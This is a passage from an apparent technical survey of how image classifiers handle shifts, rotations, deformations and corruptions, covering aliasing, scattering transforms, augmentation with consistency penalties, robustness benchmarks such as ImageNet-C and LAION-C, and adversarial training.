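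A network can be exactly equivariant to quarter turns because they map the pixel grid onto itself. For a 30-degree turn, the network has to interpolate between pixels, so the equivariance becomes approximate. Finer steps also require more computation, since each extra angle adds another feature map per filter.

### How subsampling breaks the guarantee

Networks save computation by keeping fewer positions in deeper layers. A layer with a stride of two keeps every second row and column, which leaves a quarter of the positions. Keeping every second value of the signal 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the first, gives 0, 0, 0, 0. If the signal shifts by one pixel, the same rule gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so every output value changes.

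Averaging each value with its neighbour before subsampling gives 0.5 everywhere, both before and after the shift. According to the sampling theorem, representing a signal faithfully requires at least two samples per cycle of its fastest oscillation. This signal repeats every two points, so keeping every second point leaves only one sample per cycle, which causes an error called aliasing. Averaging prevents this error by removing the fast oscillation before subsampling, but it also removes the fine detail.

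Max-pooling has the same fault. Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) separated max-pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position and is equivariant to shifts. The second discards some of those positions, which breaks that equivariance.

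The strides of successive layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network, their product is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expected exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. Subsampling can also damage rotation equivariance. For example, a layer that keeps the top-left pixel of every two-by-two block keeps a different pixel after the image rotates 90 degrees.

### How often one pixel changes the label

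Azulay and Weiss tested six standard networks on 1,000 random ImageNet images. In one test they cut a random square from each photograph, as engineers do in training, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel. One variant of this second test filled the background with blended colours, and another enlarged the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

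A one-pixel change altered the label for up to about 30% of images when small pictures were placed on large backgrounds. With ordinary crops, the rate was between 5% and 14% for the five networks in the paper's table. Even this is high, given that nobody selected the changes for their effect on the network.

Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the output of different layers of a network. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as one would expect if subsampling does cumulative damage. It also varied by photograph, from close to zero for those that resembled the training set to close to 30% for unusual ones, even with ordinary crops. Training had evidently supplied some of the invariance that the architecture lacked, but only for images like those in the training set.

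### Blurring, choosing the grid and removing aliasing

Zhang's remedy is to blur between the two steps of max-pooling, so the layer takes the maximum everywhere, blurs the result and then subsamples. This would be enough if all the later layers were linear. A small example from Azulay and Weiss shows how a nonlinear step can undo it. Take two signals that each contain a single 1, in neighbouring places, and blur them with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1:

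| Step | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blurred | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

After subsampling, both signals still add up to 8, so global pooling would give the same result for each. The threshold then removes everything from one signal and leaves a 6 in the other. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights. In tests of networks with Zhang's blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the label for about 15% of the small embedded pictures.

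Avoiding subsampling altogether can make a network invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and it was exactly invariant to shifts even for picture sizes absent from its training. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a version with subsampling. However, avoiding subsampling takes too much computation to be practical for large photographs.

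Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which requires less computation and chooses the sampling points by their content. A stride of two allows four grids, each combining the odd or even rows with the odd or even columns, and the layer keeps the grid with the largest overall response. For the one-dimensional signal 0, 1, 0, 1, the choice is between all zeros and all ones, and the layer keeps the ones whether the signal starts with 0 or 1, which is a small-scale form of canonicalisation. The method does not guarantee invariance to half-pixel shifts, because interpolation produces values that were not on any of the original grids.

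Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, aimed to cover fractional shifts too. They worked with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them by attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the image. Standard versions are not equivariant to shifts, because moving the image changes what each patch contains, and because the network adds a code for each patch's absolute position. Michaeli and Soudry made four main changes:

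- They reduced the resolution gradually, filtering out fine detail before each reduction.
- They removed the position codes.
- They raised the resolution before each nonlinear step and filtered the result before lowering it again, to limit aliasing.
- They used a form of attention that compares whole feature maps instead of individual patches. Each comparison multiplies two maps position by position and adds up the products. When the image shifts, both maps shift together, so the total stays the same.

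The starting point was XCiT, a transformer that already used this kind of attention. In the results below, the worst-case columns cover a grid of 169 positions that extends six pixels in each direction for whole-pixel shifts and three pixels for half-pixel shifts.

| XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Same label after random whole-pixel shift | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training time |
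|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free network loses almost no accuracy under the worst shift, but it takes seven times as long to train. Its invariance is not quite exact, because the nonlinear steps still create some fine detail that the filters don't remove. Polynomial activations would make it exact in theory, but they reduced accuracy considerably.

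### Shifts that a camera would produce

The shifts in this table are cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When a real camera turns slightly, it loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. A guarantee for cyclic shifts does not cover the new pixels.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the realistic case by resizing ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropping a square of 224 by 224, and moving the crop by one pixel. All 1,000 test images kept the object in view at every crop position. They checked whether the label changed, and whether the embedding's closest match among 1,300 other images of the same class changed. The table gives the share of images for which each result changed.

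| Network | Nearest image, worst one-pixel shift | Label, worst one-pixel shift | Label, random one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| open-CLIP | 43.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| AFC, built for cyclic shifts | 10.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

DINOv2 and open-CLIP are large models trained on huge image collections. The headline figure of about 40% for such models refers to the nearest image, which is a strict test. Several of the 1,300 candidates may be almost equally similar, so a small shift in the embedding can change which ranks first. This matters for image search, but the label columns are a better guide to classification.

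AFC is an earlier alias-free convolutional network. Shifman and Weiss report its failure rate as 11% in their summary and 10.2% in their detailed results. Its guarantee evidently carries over in part to realistic shifts, since it was more consistent than the much larger models on every measure.

Their own remedy, crop selection, needs no retraining. The system scores every possible 140 by 140 crop of the image with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If the image moves by a pixel, the same crop usually wins again. The rule does not have to find the object, and even a comparison with a fixed pattern of random numbers works. For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the share of images that keep the same crop under every shift is at least

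$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With $n=224$, $k=140$ and $\Delta=1$, this is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. The selection fails when the winning crop is so near the border that a shift pushes it out of view, or when a new crop with a higher score enters. For shifts of up to nine pixels the bound falls to 42%. Cropping also discards part of the picture, and DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

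Models from 2025 and 2026 still have this problem. For their comparison, Michaeli and Soudry trained the standard XCiT-Small, a 2021 design, from scratch in 2025, and it still changed its label after 8.6% of random shifts. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in DINOv2 and its 2025 successor, DINOv3. They tried to predict each patch's position from its features with a linear formula, using 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout. $R^2$ was 0.86 for a small DINOv2 model and 0.97 for DINOv3, but only 0.12 for CLIP, where 1 means perfect prediction and about 0 means no better than guessing the average position.

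The DINOv3 result is surprising because that model encodes only the relative positions of patches. In a small experiment, Pawlowsky and colleagues showed that a single layer with this type of encoding can still learn to output absolute position. Replacing the encoding with a simple penalty on the distance between patches, then retraining briefly, brought the score below zero. These tests measure features within an image, not label changes. None of these studies measured one-pixel label changes in the leading multimodal models of 2026.

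### Scattering and smooth bending

Faces and handwriting can deform in too many ways for a layer to compute a separate map for each. In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) therefore did not require exact invariance, only that a slight deformation of an image should change its representation only slightly.

Some representations that are perfectly invariant to shifts are unstable when the image is slightly stretched. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, and the strength of each wave stays the same when the image shifts. But if the image stretches by about 1%, a wave with 200 cycles across the picture becomes one with 198, which is a separate wave in the transform. Mallat showed that the resulting change grows in proportion to the frequency, so fine detail makes the representation unstable.

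His scattering transform replaces the long waves with wavelets, short ripples that each respond to a band of frequencies. The bands are wider at high frequencies, so 198 and 200 cycles fall largely within the same one. The transform works as follows:

1. **Filter.** Convolve the image with wavelets of several sizes and orientations.
2. **Take the strength.** Keep the size of each response and discard its phase. Without this step, the positive and negative parts of each ripple would cancel in the average.
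3. **Average.** Average the strengths over a window about $2^J$ pixels wide, so that small shifts have little effect.
4. **Recover detail.** Averaging hides how the strengths vary within the window, so apply the wavelets again to the output of step 2, take the strengths and average those too. Three rounds of filtering are usually enough.

The filters are fixed in advance, and only the classifier that uses the result needs training. For a displacement field $\tau$ with $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty \le 1/2$, Mallat proved that

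$$\|S(x^\tau)-S(x)\| \le C\,m\,\|x\|\left(\frac{\|\tau\|_\infty}{2^J}+\ell\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty+\|H\tau\|_\infty\right)$$

where $S(x)$ is the representation, $C$ is a constant and $m$ is one more than the number of rounds of filtering. The quantity $\|\tau\|_\infty$ is the length of the longest arrow in the field. The gradient $\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty$ measures how fast the arrows change from place to place, and $\|H\tau\|_\infty$ how abruptly that rate itself changes. The factor $\ell$ is at least 1 and grows only logarithmically, with the ratio of the largest difference between any two arrows to the gradient.

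A uniform shift of four pixels has no gradient, so with a window of 64 pixels the bracket is 4/64, or about 0.06. A uniform stretch of 2% has a gradient of 0.02 everywhere. If neighbouring arrows are half a pixel long and point in opposite directions, they differ by a full pixel from one position to the next. Although the arrows are very short, the gradient is about 1, which puts the field outside the theorem. The bound thus favours smooth bending over crumpling, as the penalty in elastic matching does.

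*Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) proves a similar bound for a simpler representation, which slides each of several templates over the image and records its best match. That bound does not need the term $\|H\tau\|_\infty$.

### A small movement can still change the label

Mallat's theorem limits how far the representation moves, but the label also depends on where the decision boundary is. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score $F_k = w_k\cdot S(x)+b_k$ for each label. The leading label $k$ is safe from a rival $j$ if the representation moves by less than

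$$\frac{F_k-F_j}{\|w_k-w_j\|}$$

If the scores differ by 2 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 4, the margin is 0.5. A bound of 0.3 on the movement then proves that $j$ cannot overtake $k$, but a bound of 0.8 leaves open whether it can. The theorem also establishes only that some constant $C$ exists, without giving its value, so it cannot by itself certify a particular picture.

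Widening the averaging window reduces the effect of shifts, but it can also reduce the margin between classes. Mallat proved that the distance between the representations of any two images never increases as the window grows. If a 1 and a 7 differ by a gentle bend, a representation that is stable to bending will place them close together. Stability helps only if the classes differ in a way the representation preserves.

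The transform gives similar protection against added patterns. A pattern $\delta$ can move the representation by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, and again the label is safe only if the margin is larger than this bound.

### What training does to built-in stability

Unlike Mallat's fixed filters, an ordinary network's filters change throughout training. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested whether the stability that pooling provides lasts through training. They deformed ImageNet pictures by moving a five-by-five grid of control points by up to 10 pixels in each direction and interpolating smoothly between them. They then measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to the typical distance between its outputs for two unrelated pictures.

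Before training, networks with pooling were more stable under deformation than networks without it, but after training the two kinds were almost equally stable at every depth. Training had made the networks with pooling more sensitive to deformation, which suggests that pooling had given them more stability than the task required. On CIFAR-10, five methods of reducing resolution led to much the same result.

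Ruderman and colleagues traced the learned stability largely to smoother filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. Such a filter works much like a blur followed by a coarser filter. Smoothing the random filters of an untrained network made it more stable. In artificial tasks where each class consisted of deformed copies of one digit, networks learned smoother filters when the deformations were stronger. Pooling therefore provides initial stability that training can change, while convolution remains equivariant whatever weights the network learns.

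Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, asked whether stable networks are also more accurate. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone.) They found that stability to deformation alone did not predict accuracy well, so they compared it with stability to noise:

$$R=\frac{\text{median of } \|f(x^\tau)-f(x)\|^2}{\text{median of } \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2}$$

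Here $\tau$ is a random smooth field that moves pixels by about one pixel, and $\eta$ is random noise with the same typical Euclidean length as the change $\tau$ makes to the pixel values. A low $R$ means smooth bending affects the output much less than noise of equal size.

$R$ was about 1 before training, and in modern networks training generally reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the correlation between $R$ and test error was 0.97. The error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R}$, so an $R$ of 1 corresponds to an error of about 20%, and an $R$ of 0.01 to about 2%. Fully connected networks, which have no shared filters, became relatively less stable during training. Petrini concluded in his later thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), that convolutional networks are particularly well suited to learning this kind of invariance.

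The correlation is striking, but it does not show that lowering $R$ would reduce the error, since better architectures may improve both. A network may also have a low $R$ partly because noise disturbs it a great deal, which raises the ratio's denominator. Tests with random fields also don't measure how the network responds to a deformation that an attacker has chosen.

Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021) tried to build tolerance of bending into the network's filters in *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness*. Their layer applies each filter in its original form and in several slightly deformed versions, and keeps the strongest response at each pixel. Deforming CIFAR-10 images cut a standard network's accuracy to 82.2%, while their network scored 85.6% on the same images. A standard network trained on deformed images did better, at 88.3%.

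The order was reversed on undistorted images, where the version with built-in invariance scored 94.5%, the standard network 92.5% and the one trained on deformed images 92.1%. But Gulshad and colleagues chose the layer's settings by their accuracy on these same test images, so the gain on them may be somewhat too high.

Building a symmetry into the network works best when the symmetry is exact and holds for every image the system will receive, as with quarter turns of a tissue sample. Every part of the network then has to respect it, including the sampling, the position encodings and the way borders are handled. If the symmetry is only approximate, as with bending, the designer should aim for a representation that changes little under the distortion and check that the change is smaller than the classifier's margins.

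## The case for learning tolerance from varied images

Falling snow, camera shake and heavy compression distort images in ways that have no exact inverse for an alignment step to apply. They also don't belong to a group of transformations that a layer could be designed to handle. Engineers can still produce many examples of them. The case for learning tolerance is that real distortions are too numerous to model one at a time, so a system should be trained on enough of them to learn which changes to ignore. Gulshad and colleagues' experiment on bending gave this some support, since a standard network trained on deformed images handled them better than one with built-in elastic filters.

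### Data augmentation

The designer needs only a program that produces the distortion and good reason to think that the label survives it. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the program draws a random distortion $a$ from a set $A$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)$$

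Here $f_\theta$ gives the scores for all labels and $\ell$ is the classification loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues were already adding distorted digits to the training set of LeNet, an early convolutional network, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*.

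This objective rewards only correct labels. Suppose a network that chooses between "cat" and "dog" gives a photograph of a cat the scores 10 and 0, and a blurred copy the scores 6 and 0. The probability of "cat" is above 99.7% for both images, so the loss is almost zero and training does little to bring the two outputs closer together.

### Alignment regularisation

A penalty on the difference supplies that reason. The loss for one image and its distorted copy becomes

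$$L = \ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f(a(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x)-f(a(x))\big\|_2^2$$

For the cat, the squared distance between the scores is $(10-6)^2=16$. Even with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.01, this adds 0.16 to the loss, about 60 times the sum of the two classification terms.

The same example shows why the penalty should compare scores rather than probabilities. The probabilities of "cat" differ by only 0.0024, which leaves a squared distance of about 0.00001. In 2020, Wang and colleagues recommended comparing scores because scores give a stronger training signal. They also recommended squaring the difference, because the absolute difference has a kink at zero. In their 2022 experiments, penalising the probabilities gave substantially worse results.

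A network can also minimise the penalty by giving every picture the same output. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* fine-tuned CLIP using only a penalty on the difference between the embeddings of an image and its JPEG-compressed copy. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Adding a second term, which kept the embeddings of unaltered images close to those of the original network, held accuracy at 68.0%. The classification terms in the formula above also prevent this loss of accuracy, provided $\lambda$ is not too large.

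### Which penalty works best

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared six penalties on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Four were the squared distance, the sum of absolute differences, cosine similarity and KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The other two, the Wasserstein distance and a small network trained to tell distorted from undistorted outputs, compare whole batches of outputs.

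Besides rotation, the tests covered loss of fine texture and changes of contrast, including turning the picture into a negative. The network was trained only on the original and one extreme version, such as the 60-degree rotation, but the tests also included intermediate versions. The CIFAR-10 results for the squared distance were as follows.

| Distortion | Undistorted accuracy: no augmentation | Augmentation | With penalty | Worst-case accuracy: no augmentation | Augmentation | With penalty |
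|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 88.5% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 38.3% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| Rotation | 88.5% | 81.1% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| Contrast | 88.5% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 54.5% | 77.7% | 83.4% |

Augmentation accounts for most of the gain in every row. The penalty adds between two and six points of worst-case accuracy, and on texture and rotation it costs three or four points on undistorted images. (The worst case here covers only five or six versions of each image.)

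Wang and colleagues recommend the squared distance as the best general choice, but it isn't best in every test. For rotation on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein penalty had a slightly lower worst-case accuracy, at 49.4%, but its accuracy on undistorted images was 87.5%, compared with 78.1% for the squared distance. It seems the better choice if most images are upright. KL divergence did well on rotated digits, but in the MNIST texture test its average accuracy was 68.7% with a spread of 41 points, which suggests that one of the three training runs failed.

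They also proved an upper bound on worst-case error. Under several assumptions, it is at most the training error on undistorted images, plus

$$\sum_i \big\|p(x_i)-p(x_i')\big\|_1$$

plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here $p$ gives the network's probabilities and $x_i'$ is the most damaging version of training image $x_i$. The bound offers a reason to penalise differences, but hardly a usable guarantee. As stated, it adds up the differences over the training set without dividing by the number of images. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an average difference of 0.00002 already brings the sum to 1, and no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

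Wang and colleagues compared this kind of training with designs that undo rotation or build in a response to it. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at every 15 degrees and averaged the accuracy over rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. For the second column, training used the squared penalty and, for each image, the listed rotation that gave the highest loss.

| Network | Ordinary training | Augmentation and penalty |
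|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-34 | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Spatial transformer | 45.9% | 62.9% |
| Group convolution | 38.5% | 73.8% |

The standard network trained on rotated images outperformed both special designs trained without them. The test put group convolution at a disadvantage, because it is exactly equivariant only to quarter turns and the tested range of rotations included none. Even so, the best result came from combining group convolution with training on rotated images, so the two approaches can complement each other.

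### Aligning the evidence as well as the output

Two outputs can agree for different reasons. A network might recognise a motorcycle by its wheels in one photograph and by the road beneath it in a shifted copy. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, add a penalty for this kind of inconsistency. It works in three steps:

1. **Find the evidence.** Divide the image into 16 regions and hide them all. Uncover one region at a time, choosing the one that best supports the network's label, until the visible regions alone give that label a score of 0.7.
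2. **Move it.** Flip or otherwise transform the image, and work out where each chosen region has gone.
3. **Compare.** Repeat the search on the transformed image. At each step, the region $r^*$ that corresponds to the original choice should score higher than any other candidate $r$.

If $q$ is the score of a region and $\delta$ a required lead, the penalty for each rival is

$$\max\big(0,\ q(r)-q(r^*)+\delta\big)$$

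A second penalty applies if the label's score from the chosen regions drops below the threshold. Training uses both penalties only on images that the network labels correctly and confidently from a small area, because using them on other images would reinforce bad evidence.

On a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, the overlap between the evidence the network used before and after an image was flipped rose from 0.14 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, skewed and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, though the second became slightly less accurate on crops and rotations. These gains are small, and even with an overlap of 0.27, most of the evidence is in different places. The method may be more useful for checking why a network chose a label than for making the label more reliable.

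### Networks that learned only the noise they saw

A network trained on one set of distortions may still fail on others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They first measured how well people and three standard networks named objects in images degraded in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. In 82,880 laboratory trials, people saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of noise to limit further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and uniform noise.

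Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, each on one type of distortion, and each was much more accurate than people on that type. One was trained on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. At medium noise strength, it labelled 80.3% of images correctly, compared with 45.6% for people. But the same network scored 6.2%, no better than guessing, on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It scored only 8.1% on clean colour photographs.

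The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. Training on more varied images did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on eight types of image, with one of the two noises left out, scored between 11% and 14% on the missing noise, while networks trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on every possible distortion is not feasible because the number of distortions is unlimited.

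### ImageNet-C and the problem of familiar distortions

A test of general tolerance therefore needs distortions that were absent from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C for this purpose by applying 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Each corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruption also varies between photographs, so each one has a different fog pattern, for example.

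Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at strength $s$ of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the overall score, mCE, is its average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On clean images its error rate was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, which is a ratio of 55%. Corruption thus removed much of its lead. A second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, to measure only the damage done by the corruption. By that measure, networks had become slightly worse between AlexNet and ResNet.

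An ImageNet-C score measures tolerance of unfamiliar distortions only if the benchmark's corruptions are new to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on its 15 corruptions, and supplied four others for development. They allowed training on different distortions, but Eric Mintun and colleagues found in 2021 that some augmentations improved ImageNet-C scores only because they resembled the benchmark's corruptions.

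Training sets drawn from the web then unintentionally weakened ImageNet-C as a test of tolerance. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of several hundred million web images, for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures in all four groups. The training data of a model trained on such a collection probably includes many examples of blur, snow and compression, so a high score might reflect either general tolerance or familiarity with these corruptions.

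### LAION-C and distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even among web images:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** slides parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 figures such as circles and stars.
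- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker.

The benchmark has 131,040 images across 16 broad categories and five distortion strengths. It is about 70 units from LAION on a standard measure of the distance between image collections, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that the distortions are less familiar, but cannot prove that no training image resembled them.

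Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" row below combines the top scorers on each. EVA-Giant is a large transformer whose training included predicting hidden parts of images.

| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Giant | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
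| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

EVA-Giant's lead comes from the last three columns. The best people did better than it on the other distortions, although another model from the same family nearly matched them on glitched images and beat them on lines. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, averaged 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions.

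This is a large change from 2018, but part of the advantage may come from cues other than the object itself. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models infer its category from the visible background. EVA was also trained on images with hidden parts, which may have made the covered pictures more familiar to it than intended. Models and people tended to fail on different images, which also suggests that they relied on different cues.

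Fine-tuning one model on the LAION-C distortions raised its accuracy on images distorted with vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so these images still contained enough information to identify most objects. The result matches the 2018 finding that training directly on a known distortion can largely solve it. LAION-C will therefore lose its value as a benchmark as soon as such images enter ordinary training sets.

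### Stable embeddings and correct labels

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (April 2026) reports less favourable results with milder distortions. It tests four CLIP and two DINOv2 models on nine common edits, including JPEG compression, brightness changes, blur and frost, and finds them generally not robust. The two studies disagree largely because they measure different things.

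LAION-C scores models by how many labels they get right, while the 2026 study mainly measures how far an image's embedding moves. Each embedding has length 1, and the main score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all tested versions of an image. A radius of 0 means the embeddings are identical, and 1 is the worst possible value. For JPEG compression on ImageNet, the average radius was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. For defocus blur, the CLIP model had the lower average, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

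With a radius of 0.084, the embeddings of any two versions differ in direction by at most about 10 degrees. Whether this is large depends on how far apart the embeddings of unrelated pictures are, which the score does not take into account. There is also no threshold below which a model counts as robust.

The study's accuracy figures are less alarming than its conclusion. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model scored 86.6% on unedited ImageNet images. Across the nine edits, it lost 1.9 points on average and at most 4.4, for defocus blur. CLIP, which used only written category names, started at 68.4% and lost 4.5 points on average and 9.4 at most. An edit can move an image's embedding without pushing it across a decision boundary, and LAION-C's 16 broad categories probably leave more room for such movement than ImageNet's 1,000.

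Still, edits with a larger average radius tended to cause larger losses of accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.9. The movement matters directly when the output is a quantity instead of a label. In a test of estimating the distance to each point in a room, frost raised DINOv2's typical error by about a third, from 0.35 to 0.47.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already separated consistency from accuracy in 2019. Their ImageNet-P benchmark, a companion to ImageNet-C, shows a network a sequence of slightly changing pictures and counts how often its label switches, whether or not the label is right. A network that always gave the same wrong answer would score perfectly on ImageNet-P and fail ImageNet-C.

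### What average accuracy leaves out

Both ImageNet-C and LAION-C report averages over sampled distortions, and such an average can be nearly perfect even when worst-case accuracy is zero.

An average score also depends on the mix of distortions in the test. ImageNet-C gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression, regardless of the climate where the system will be used. A good average can also hide a serious weakness. BEiT-v2, another large transformer, averaged 47.7% on LAION-C, slightly above the average person, but scored only 11.8% on images distorted with geometric shapes, where even ResNet-50 scored 21.2%.

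Learning from varied images is the natural choice when a program can imitate a distortion but no formula can undo it. The designer should train on as many kinds of distortion as possible, keep at least one whole kind out of training, and report the accuracy on each kind separately. If later stages use the embedding itself, it is worth adding a penalty on changes in the output, with a weight small enough that the network can still tell different objects apart.

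## The case for training against the worst distortion

A network trained on random distortions learns to classify images correctly under most of them, but an attacker needs only one distortion that causes an error and can keep trying until they find one. Adversarial training is based on the idea that if the goal is worst-case accuracy, the network should train on the worst distortions.

The method changes one operation in the formula for data augmentation, which averages the loss over random distortions. In the form that Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, uses for rotations, shifts and similar transformations, adversarial training takes the maximum instead:

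$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(a(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the distortion in $A$ that gives this image the highest loss while the weights $\theta$ are fixed. For the outer minimum, the engineer adjusts the weights until even that loss is low.

A low maximum loss is much more useful than a low average loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a maximum below $\log 2$ (about 0.69) means that the probability of the correct label exceeds one half for every distortion in the set, so the classifier labels all of them correctly. With a low average, the classifier can still fail completely on a few distortions.

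Finding the true worst distortion is usually infeasible, so training uses the worst one that a quick search can find. The results therefore depend heavily on the quality of the search.

### One training step

Suppose the allowed set contains rotations and shifts, and the next training image is a photograph of a horse. One step might go like this:

1. Draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift, apply each to the photograph, and compute the network's loss on each copy. Say nine copies have a loss of 0.05, which means the network gives "horse" a probability of 95%. The tenth, turned by 27 degrees and moved by three pixels, has a loss of 3, which means a probability of 5%.
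2. Keep the tenth copy and discard the others.
3. Work out how each weight affects the loss on that copy, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

The next time this photograph comes up in training, the network's weights will have changed, and a different rotation may be the worst. Data augmentation would have picked one rotated copy at random. In this example, nine times out of ten the network would already label that copy correctly and have little left to learn from it.

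Engstrom and colleagues call this worst-of-10 training. Each image needs ten forward passes (computing the output) and one backward pass (computing how each weight affects the error). Ordinary training needs one of each, so worst-of-10 training takes about six times as long.

For pixel-bounded perturbations, projected gradient descent usually replaces the random draws. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four ImageNet networks trained with three gradient steps per image to find a damaging pattern. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so this training should take roughly four times as long as ordinary training.

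### Rotations and shifts

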